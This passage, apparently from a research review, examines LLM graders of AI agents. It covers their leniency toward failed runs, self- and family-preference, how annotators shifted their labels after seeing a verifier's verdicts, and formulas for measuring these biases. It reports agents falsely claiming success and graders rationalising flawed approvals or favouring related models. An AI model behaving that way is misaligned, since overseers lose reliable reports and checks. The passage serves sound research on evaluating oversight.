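The Universal Verifier also had an advantage on the 140 runs because its designer had developed it on them. Over 32 experiments, he changed the prompts and the program, measured agreement with these labels each time, and kept what worked. The 106 runs are the better test in this respect, but only about one in six of them succeeded, going by the published error rates. Marking every run as a failure would therefore have matched the labels about 84% of the time. The verifier's 88% is a little better than that, and both older graders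 did worse.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's lead to its design, because giving GPT-5.2 to the older graders didn't close the gap in kappa. The comparison supports this explanation for kappa, but the model accounts for much of the improvement in false passes. When WebVoyager's evaluator switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, its false pass rate on the 140 runs fell from 45% to 10%, while its false fail rate rose from 24% to 44%. GPT-5.2 was also strict in the study by Sun and colleagues, where it wrongly passed only 8% of failures and wrongly failed 27% of successes. A false pass rate near zero therefore reflects both a strict model and a careful procedure.

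### What happened when annotators saw the verdict

The outside annotators labelled each of the 106 runs twice. The first time, they saw the task, the run and the verifier's rubric without any scores. The second time, they also saw the verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's agreement with people | 79% | 91% |
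| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| False pass rate | 5% | 4% |
| False fail rate | 62% | 35% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, or 16.6%. They changed 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success, each time matching the verifier's verdict. In the remaining case they moved away from its verdict. The published rates imply that the share of runs that people considered successful fell from about 28% to about 16%, close to the roughly 14% that the verifier had passed.

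The verifier's reported kappa of 0.58 is an average over three runs, measured against the second set of labels. Rosset and colleagues compare it with the kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators and conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But on the first set of labels, which people gave before seeing the verifier's verdict, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators.

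The older graders' figures for the 106 runs use the same labels, which had moved toward the Universal Verifier's verdicts but not toward the older graders'. That shift may explain some of the older graders' shortfall on this set.

There is a good case for the revised labels, because the annotators had often missed real errors. One had accepted a run in which the agent looked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so its choice seemed sound, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results. People make such mistakes even under better conditions. Sun and colleagues used three annotators per run and still found 18 wrong labels when they re-examined 373 difficult runs.

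The other explanation is that people tend to accept a detailed, confident argument when asked whether they agree with it. Separating the two explanations would have required showing some annotators deliberately wrong verdicts, which this study did not do. The 34 changes therefore mix correction and persuasion in unknown proportions.

This matters more if the grader and agent are related. Suppose a grader passes a related agent's failed run because it shares the agent's misreading of the task, and explains its verdict well. An annotator who reads the explanation before labelling may accept the same misreading. The human label then contains the error it was meant to detect, and agreement between grader and annotator goes up. Even the first set of labels wasn't wholly independent here, because the verifier's model had written the rubric the annotators used.

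### False successes and general leniency

General leniency is a grader's tendency to pass failed runs, whichever model produced them. The best evidence for how common it is comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested 27 graders on 1,019 runs. Three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action in each run and wrote down the reasons for their verdict. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and discarded 109 that still had quality problems. The labels are probably more reliable than those in most studies, but a grader in ordinary use will also face unclear runs like the ones the reviewers removed.

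Agreement with these labels ranged from 69.4% to 89.7%. The false pass rate was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12% for GPT-5.5, 31% for GPT-4o and 54% for the small Qwen3-VL-30B. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one across all 27 graders, and by about two to one among the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the grader accepted an unfinished task.

Sun and colleagues call many of these runs false successes, because the agent ends by claiming a result it didn't achieve. In one, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the numbers it was supposed to use were visibly not zero. The zero on the screen is the only sign of failure in a record that otherwise shows a sensible plan, a completed action and a successful save.

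The Hard subset contains 284 runs chosen for being deceptive, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 30% of the failed runs, GPT-4o passed 83%, and Qwen3-VL-30B passed 98.5%. Average accuracy was 52%. Because of how the runs were chosen, these figures don't estimate how graders do on everyday work. But they show that a grader with 81% agreement on a broad set, as GPT-4o had, can be nearly useless for the failures that look most like successes.

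Not every grader was lenient. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrongly failed a larger share of successes than the share of failures they wrongly passed. But leniency also appeared on tasks that other people had created. On OSWorld, which uses state checks, 88% of the errors made by eight graders were wrong passes.

Andrade and colleagues studied the same tendency under the name "agreement bias". They tested models from more than 13 families, with at least 28 grading prompts, on about 1,300 tasks involving websites, desktop computers and simulated robotics. In the worst cases, the graders detected only half of the failures. In one example, an agent had to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. The grader approved a flawed attempt and wrote out reasoning to justify the approval.

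The bias also appeared when agent and grader ran on different models, for both weak and strong agents, so it doesn't require a shared origin. It grew with the gap in capability between agent and grader, and it was worse when the grader graded only success or failure than when it could use a finer scale. Longer reasoning didn't remove the bias, and a majority vote over several gradings didn't help much.

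Andrade and colleagues used test scripts as their standard instead of new human labels. They first corrected scripts that contained errors, for example in how they read text or what they required for success. They then compared the corrected scripts' results with human labels from another project and found near-perfect agreement. This standard is sound for tasks with a checkable result, but it covers less of what people would call success on open-ended requests.

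It is less certain why models do this. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may lead a model to confuse what is true with what pleases human raters. They also found that the models could usually describe what a successful run should look like but failed to use that information when grading. Having the model describe the desired behavior before judging the run raised the share of failures it detected by up to 25 percentage points.

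General leniency makes self-preference harder to recognise. A grader that passes 30% of a related agent's failed runs may favour that agent, or it may pass 30% of any agent's failed runs. Comparing the related agent with an unrelated one helps only if the two are about equally capable, since leniency also depends on the capability of the agent being graded. The WebJudge results are consistent with this. GPT-4o passed 14 to 20% of failures by the four weaker agents, but 28% and 37% by the two stronger ones, one of which came from Anthropic.

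### Which pairs of grader and agent the studies covered

Several studies included related pairs, but most were not designed to compare them with unrelated ones. WebVoyager paired GPT-4V with itself, and its agreement figure included no grader or agent from another company. *An Illusion of Progress?* had GPT-4o grade three agents that ran on GPT-4o, and its results by agent allow the rough comparison above. AgentRewardBench allows a similar one. A study of blind goal-directedness, in which agents pursue a task regardless of whether they should, used one OpenAI model, o4-mini, to grade an agent that ran on another, GPT-4.1.

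OSReward uses agents and graders from different model families, so it contains many related and unrelated agent-grader pairs, all with careful human labels. But Sun and colleagues report each grader's accuracy over all agents combined. The 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 includes its verdicts on Claude agents, and a lower false pass rate on other agents' runs could hide a higher one on Claude agents' runs.

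Sun and colleagues report that kappa between two graders averaged 0.731 within a model family and 0.709 across families. Related graders therefore agree only slightly more than unrelated ones do, which suggests that much of their error is common to all families. But these figures only measure agreement between graders, and graders could still favor agents from their own family. Sun and colleagues released the labelled runs, so a developer could check for this by rerunning a grader on them and splitting the results by the agent's model, provided that the release identifies it.

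All 246 runs in CUAVerifierBench come from Fara-7B, so the benchmark can't show whether a judge's agreement with humans differs between agents. Its kappas of 0.64 and 0.58 measure the Universal Verifier's agreement with human labels on that one small model. Rosset and colleagues also re-scored runs by a GPT-5 agent, but without human labels. The human studies for MM-ToolSandBox and iOSWorld used runs from several model families.

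Other checks are too small to split by pair. EVIDENT's set has 126 trajectories, and the check in BrowserArena, another evaluation of web agents, covers 25 items. With only 25 items, one changed verdict moves the agreement rate by four percentage points, and splitting them among even three agents would leave about eight each.

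## Measuring favouritism separately from quality

A judge that scores its own outputs above other models' outputs may be biased, or its outputs may be better. Collecting more examples doesn't show which is true, because either could produce the same gap in scores. Most methods for telling the two apart come from research on judges of text, where a judge usually compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

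### The raw gap

The simplest measure is the judge's average score for its own outputs minus its average score for other models' outputs. According to *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng used this gap in 2024 to study whether models that recognise their own writing also favour it. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that models and people gave to the same answers. They took it as a sign of bias when a judge gave its own answers a higher win rate than people did, but didn't state the assumptions behind that conclusion.

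Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, show why the raw gap is ambiguous. They model the probability that a judge prefers its own answer as

P(judge picks own answer) = σ(δ + b)

where δ is how much better the judge's answer really is, b is the judge's bias toward it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge with better answers (δ = 1, b = 0) picks itself 73% of the time. So does a biased judge whose answers are no better than the others (δ = 0, b = 1). The raw gap measures bias only if δ averages zero, which is unlikely for the strong models that people most want as judges.

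### Comparing the judge with people

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human preferences to account for quality. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They adapted a definition of fairness for classifiers, under which a fair judge agrees with people equally often whether people preferred the judge's own answer or the other one:

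bias = P(judge picks own | people prefer own) − P(judge picks other | people prefer other)

GPT-4 had the highest value of the eight models tested. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. People preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or about 42%. The difference between these rates is 0.52. Three weaker models had negative values, which means they tended to underrate their own answers.

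The same counts also support the much milder conclusion that GPT-4's win rate was only 2.3 points higher when it was its own judge. It picked its own output in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, or 89.9%, while people picked it in 87.6%.

The two figures differ so much partly because ordinary mistakes affect the first one. Suppose a model's answers are truly better in 88% of pairs, and the model and human voters each misjudge one pair in ten at random. The model will agree with the voters 89% of the time when they prefer its answer and 54% when they prefer the other, a gap of 0.35 without any favouritism. GPT-4's gap is larger, but working out how much of it is favouritism would require the error rates of both GPT-4 and the human voters.

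### Subtracting a reference judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues compare win rates directly. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate from a "gold" reference:

DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The reference is the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The method assumes that their biases are small or cancel out, so that the vote reflects quality.

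On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% on the same pairs, and the gold panel gave them 54.5%. By the panel's standard, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points. Comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested that Qwen favored itself.

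The panel is an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs that people also judged, it agreed with them on 74%, and it gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from people. With so few pairs, the three-point difference could be due to chance, but some of the biases under study are no larger.

A high DBG score can also mean that a model can't judge quality. The score was 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, and Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that picks winners at random gives itself half the wins. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42%, even though it doesn't favour its own answers.

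### Separate terms for self and family

Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate favoritism with a regression, which also lets them separate self-preference from family preference. In slightly simplified notation, it is

judge's score = a + β·S + γ·own + λ·family + η + error

S is the average score that people gave the output. a is how lenient or strict the judge is overall, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ measures family preference. η allows for constant differences between evaluation criteria such as helpfulness and conciseness. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, a judge will give 0.65 to its own output and 0.40 to another model's when people gave both 0.5.

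Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and scored the resulting 5,364 outputs on up to six criteria. Three trained people also scored each output. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-preference, while Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower than their human scores warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small on the scoring scale but could still change a ranking, because nearly all average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

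The regression works only if the human scores capture quality well. If they are noisy, β comes out too low, and γ includes part of any real advantage in the judge's outputs. Noise is a concern because, although all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. The regression also assumes that people and judges share other preferences, such as one for longer answers. If only the judge likes long answers and its own outputs happen to be long, γ will be too high. However, adding a term for length barely changed the estimates, and replacing the human scores with scores from unrelated models gave similar results.

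### How much of the preference is deserved

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. The study used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models.

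Models that solved more tasks were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three sets. The same models preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. On pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, when the strong models chose their own answer, they were usually right. For Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, those choices were right about 97% of the time in mathematics and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two sets. An accurate judge with good answers ought to prefer them, so making it choose its own answers less often could make it less accurate.

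However, how often a judge is right when it chooses itself depends heavily on the other model. Against Mistral-7B on the mathematics problems, 99.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of itself were right. The published rates imply that Qwen's answer was the correct one in about 99% of these pairs, so a judge that always chose itself would have scored about the same. Against GPT-4o, a stronger competitor, the share was 87% in mathematics, 45% on the multiple-choice questions and 40% on the programming tasks. Most of Qwen's choices of itself on the last two sets were therefore wrong.

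### What remains when the judge is wrong

To measure harmful preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues look only at pairs in which the judge's answer is wrong and the other is right:

harmful preference = P(judge picks own | own wrong, other right)

Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer in 86% of such pairs in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models generally made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they picked their own answer more often.

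The 86% is an average over the seven competitors, weighted equally. Qwen picked itself every time against five of them. One of the five was Mistral-7B, and the published rates imply at most about four such problems in that pairing. The figure was 53% against GPT-4o, which was more often right where Qwen was wrong.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. It failed the question, after all, and might be fooled by any model's mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

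excess preference = P(judge picks own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

The test keeps the better answer in the pair the same. When it was applied to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluations in all, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Qwen2.5-0.5B judged much like the coin flipper described above. It gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of being better, and other models' inferior answers 50.0%.

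The average combines very different results. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries less support than it gave other models' inferior ones. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 54% to 20% in mathematics and from 62% to 19% on the multiple-choice questions. There were only 20 mathematics questions and 50 multiple-choice questions, but both remaining effects were statistically significant. The low average therefore doesn't rule out substantial self-preference in a particular strong judge.

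Another model's wrong answer might be easier to spot, but Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, or only models about as accurate as the judge. However, their matching rule allows the other model to come from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge also favors the replacement because another Qwen model wrote it, the test subtracts that family preference along with the judge's ordinary mistakes.

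*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the effect of quality by measuring bias only on pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10, and two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. Bias is how often a judge picks its own answer in these pairs, minus a baseline from pairs that don't include its answers. Judges must first show they can recognise the better answer when the difference is large, which excludes models that choose at random. Across 20 models, more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

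The threshold is very small for these scores, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. Averaging their scores reduces this noise, and on deliberately difficult pairs the method agreed with people 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good. Still, some of the pairs treated as equal probably contain a better answer that a judge would be right to prefer.

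### Four families judging each other

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave the same answers to different judges, so they did not need to measure quality. They used models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge assessed its own answers, so the study measures only family preference. Each family's judge compared all six pairs of candidate families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

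Each comparison divides one point between two candidates. If the judge picks a different winner when the candidates' order is swapped, each gets half a point. P(j,c) is the average number of points per comparison that judge family j gives candidate family c. The next table compares two ways to look for favoritism in these averages. Its second and third columns of figures can be calculated from the first, because each judge's four averages add up to 2.

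| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Difference within the judge | Support from the other three judges | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

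Comparing candidates within one judge makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not biased at all. But comparing different judges on the same candidate shows that both families got the same lift of 7.6 percentage points from their own judge. The four lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 points and average 6.7.

The reason becomes clear if each average is split into parts:

P(j,c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j,c)

Here b(c) is the general strength of candidate family c, and g(j,c) is any extra support it gets from judge family j. By definition, b sums to zero over the four families, and g sums to zero over the candidates for each judge and over the judges for each candidate. So for any family f, the other three values of b average −b(f)/3, and the other three values of g in the same row or column as g(f,f) average −g(f,f)/3.

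Within judge f, the difference between its own family and the others is

[b(f) + g(f,f)] − [−b(f)/3 − g(f,f)/3] = (4/3) × [b(f) + g(f,f)]

Between judges, with candidate f held fixed, it is

[b(f) + g(f,f)] − [b(f) − g(f,f)/3] = (4/3) × g(f,f)

Only the first result is affected by the family's strength. Qwen was the strongest candidate, which raised its first result by about 8.4 points. Yi was the weakest, which lowered its first result by about 8.0 points and hid its judge's preference.

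The second comparison still measures each judge against the other judges, which have preferences of their own. When a Qwen judge favors Qwen over Llama, Llama loses support, so the Llama judge looks more generous to Llama by comparison. If every judge takes the extra support for its own family equally from the other three, the Llama judge's own favoritism accounts for about 1.3 of Llama's 3.4 points. The corresponding figures for the other families are between 6 and 7 points, so this affects Llama most.

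Inconsistent judging probably weakened the measured effect. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the order changed, and for Gemma this happened in 78.8%. If a judge picks the answer it considers better with probability p each time, random mistakes alone produce two different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Gemma must therefore often have picked an answer because of its position. Splitting the point on such pairs cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any family preference. On the pairs with a consistent winner, the average lift was 21 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because keeping only those pairs also changes the mix of judges and pairs.

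The average lift stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It was 6.6 points when smaller judges ran at higher numerical precision, but it fell to 3.7 points when the Qwen judge was left out. The models were all open and from older generations, and the prompts didn't test mathematics or code with checkable answers.

### The human check and the role of familiarity

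Awuni and colleagues also asked three people to label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. They excluded one person under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. In a regression on 248 of these pairs, the coefficient for a shared family was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. Awuni and colleagues conclude that the differences in quality that people see don't explain the effect.

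The human labels are noisy, and leaving out the pairs on which the two people disagreed probably removed many of the closest cases. A more basic limit is that the study's design almost guaranteed that adding these labels would hardly lower the coefficient. All four judges assessed all 248 pairs, so each answer, good or bad, was assessed once by a judge from its own family and three times by other judges. Human labels of quality therefore can't be correlated with shared family.

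The check also doesn't show which judge was right. The Qwen judge might support Qwen's answers more because it detects strengths that the others miss. Testing this would require comparing how often the related and unrelated judges agree with people about the same answers. Awuni and colleagues report agreement with people only for the panel as a whole, which matched the human label on 57.1% of the 266 pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 42.1%.

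The same text can be more familiar to one judge than to another, even though its quality doesn't change. For each answer, Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability that the judge model assigned to the first 400 characters. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the coefficient for shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

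This doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Coefficients in this type of regression can change for technical reasons when researchers add a variable, and something else could make an answer both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. An experiment to test whether familiarity causes the bias would have to vary predictability while keeping quality the same. The remaining coefficient was statistically significant, so predictability as measured here didn't account for all of the preference.

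### Changing the judge and holding the outputs fixed

The comparison between judges can be extended to scores for single outputs, which is how most graders assess agents. In the four-family study, every judge had the same number of points to hand out, so none could be more lenient overall. Graders that return success or failure have no such limit. A second subtraction removes their general leniency:

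D = [R(related) − U(related)] − [R(unrelated) − U(unrelated)]

R is the average score from the related judge, and U is the average score from an unrelated judge. The words in brackets show whether the outputs are related to judge R. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences.

Suppose a grader related to an agent passes 31% of that agent's runs, while an unrelated grader passes 22% of the same runs. The quality of the runs can't explain the nine-point difference, but the first grader may just be more lenient. On runs from another agent, unrelated to either grader, they pass 27% and 21%. The first grader is therefore six points more lenient even without a shared origin, which leaves three points as the estimate of favouritism.

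Human labels can replace the unrelated grader. In the WebJudge results, GPT-4o overstated the success of OpenAI-based agents by 9.1 points and that of Claude agents by 5.1 points, so D is 4.0 points. A developer mainly worried about wrong passes can do the same calculation using only failed runs.

The estimate assumes that the second grader is unrelated to both agents, which is hard to confirm. It also assumes that, apart from any favouritism, the difference in leniency between the graders is the same for both agents. That may not hold if one agent is much more capable. In the example, if capable agents fool the first grader more easily than the second, and the first grader's relative is the stronger agent, some or all of the three points could come from this difference rather than favouritism.

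## Why a judge favours outputs from related models

Researchers have proposed four reasons why a judge may favour outputs from a related model: it may recognise its own writing, it may give higher scores to text it can easily predict, training may pass one model's preferences on to another, and related models may make the same mistakes. More than one of these can operate at once, and a measured difference in scores doesn't show which are responsible. The cause matters to anyone who sets up a grader, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

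### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and picked the better one and, in a separate prompt, the one it had written. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

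The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Their accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition. Better summaries are unlikely to explain both increases, because judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with an author's name, sometimes the wrong one. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. False labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

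Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. They fine-tuned other models on unrelated skills, such as judging length or counting vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuning didn't distort the result. But fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices between two texts. Greater confidence can move a model's scores further from 50% on both recognition and preference without one affecting the other.

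Later evidence is mixed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. Their measure is a ratio of false pass rates:

ratio = false pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

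The researchers asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio (where 1 means no self-preference) was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The differences were smaller on instruction-following tasks (1.16 and 1.09) and medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78). These results fit the self-recognition account, although a judge might also claim a program because the program seems correct, in which case approval would cause the apparent recognition.

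*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that, for questions about long documents, superficial changes to an answer affected both judges' recognition of their own answers and their preference for them. Weaker judges recognised their own answers less often and favoured them less.

The main objection is that models are often bad at recognising their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports poor results for models including GPT-5 and Gemini, and hints about the possible authors hardly helped. In the 2024 experiments, recognition was also weaker when a model saw one summary instead of two. With one summary, only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance, and it tended not to identify any text as its own, even when it was. A judge could still respond to features of its own writing without being able to say that it wrote the text. If so, part of the account would hold, but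 self-recognition would be hard to tell apart from familiarity.

### Text that is easy to predict

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 4 if every token had a probability of one quarter. The likelihoods that Awuni and colleagues measured correspond to perplexities of roughly 2 for text from the judge's own family and 4 for other text.

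Wataoka and colleagues had six open models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and measured each answer's perplexity, which is lower when the judge finds the text more predictable. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. The comparison with people matters because predictable answers may also be clearer, so people may prefer them too. Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

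The researchers then separated pairs that contained the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. For four of the models, win rates were similar in both groups at the same difference in perplexity. Each judge's own answers were, on average, more predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text would make it favour them even if it couldn't tell which answers were its own.

GPT-4's perplexities weren't available, so the explanation is untested for the model with the strongest self-preference in the study. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the dataset had no answers by these models, so it couldn't show whether they favoured their own.

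A judge may favour its own answers for more than their predictable wording. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 simply gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may favour answers that follow their own policies, such as stating a limitation before answering.

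If judges favoured their own outputs only because those outputs were familiar, the preference should disappear when other models' outputs are equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues compared only the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. The ratio was 0.94 for instruction following, 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for programming. Familiarity could therefore explain the result for instruction following but probably not the one for programming. The comparison is rough because a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others in that quarter.

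*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the effect of writing style by having judges assess selections that models had made. Each model had a distinct pattern of selection, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but self-preference was not significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. Explicitly labelling a selection as the judge's own or another model's did affect the scores. This suggests that a grader may be less likely to favour a related agent's clicks than its prose, although the selections in this experiment are only loosely analogous to an agent's run on a website.

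### Preferences passed on through training

A model trained on another model's answers also picks up that model's habits, such as its tone and formatting. If the teacher model later judges the student's answers, it may reward those habits. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

The experiment described earlier used, as students, versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid traces of other teachers. Each student was then trained on one teacher's answers. Finally, the teachers compared pairs of students on their answers to two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

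Let WR(i,j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of teacher i. The preference leakage score compares the two judges' win rates for the same student and averages the result over both students. After simplification, the formula is

PLS = ½ × { [WR(i,i) − WR(i,j)] / [WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)] + [WR(j,j) − WR(j,i)] / [WR(j,j) + WR(j,i)] }

If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score is (62 − 38) / (62 + 38), or 24%. Li and colleagues found a similar score of 23.6% for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and 27.9% for the corresponding Qwen students.

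Further tests with the Mistral students varied how the judge was related to the teacher:

| Judge's relation to the student's teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers; student trained on the same questions | 19.3% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers; student trained on different questions | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
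| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

A judge can favour a student model even when the student learned from it only through an intermediate model. For example, when GPT-4o was the judge and taught a Mistral model that then taught a second one, the preference score was nearly as high as when GPT-4o taught the student directly.

The score also depended on how the student learned. When the teachers only judged which of two existing answers was better, the score fell to 5.2%. When the student's prompt merely included a few of a teacher's answers, the score was −2.7%. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data reduced the leakage in proportion, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

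Smaller students showed more leakage, and the smallest models tested in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, showed the most. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur in the training answers, such as their format, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

Better evidence suggests that surface features account for some of the effect. In 82.4% of cases, a small text classifier correctly identified which of three teacher models had trained the student that wrote an answer. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers, so leakage doesn't seem to require a judge that can identify its student. When a Qwen model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead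 reduced it to 9.8%. However, the rewriting may also have introduced Qwen's own style or changed the quality of the answers.

A comparison between two judges can miss a preference they share. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero with both kinds of student, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Perhaps neither judge favoured its student, or perhaps their preferences were so similar that they cancelled out.

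### The same mistakes

Suppose a user in Leeds asks an agent to add a dentist's appointment on 04/05, meaning 4 May, to a calendar that displays the day before the month. The agent reads the date as April 5 and creates the appointment on that day. The final screenshot shows an appointment on April 5, so a grader that also puts the month first passes the run.

The grader would make the same mistake if the agent had written nothing, or if someone had rewritten its reasoning in another model's style, so it isn't rewarding the agent's style. But if the grader misreads dates this way more often on runs by related agents, because those agents misread them too, they still get an unfair advantage.

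Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Their measure compares what two models answer, without looking at how the models work internally, an approach called functional similarity. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects agreement for chance:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For each multiple-choice question, the observed agreement c_obs is the probability that the two models would pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement c_exp assumes that the models are independent but keeps their average probabilities of choosing the correct option, a₁ and a₂. If every question has k options,

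c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

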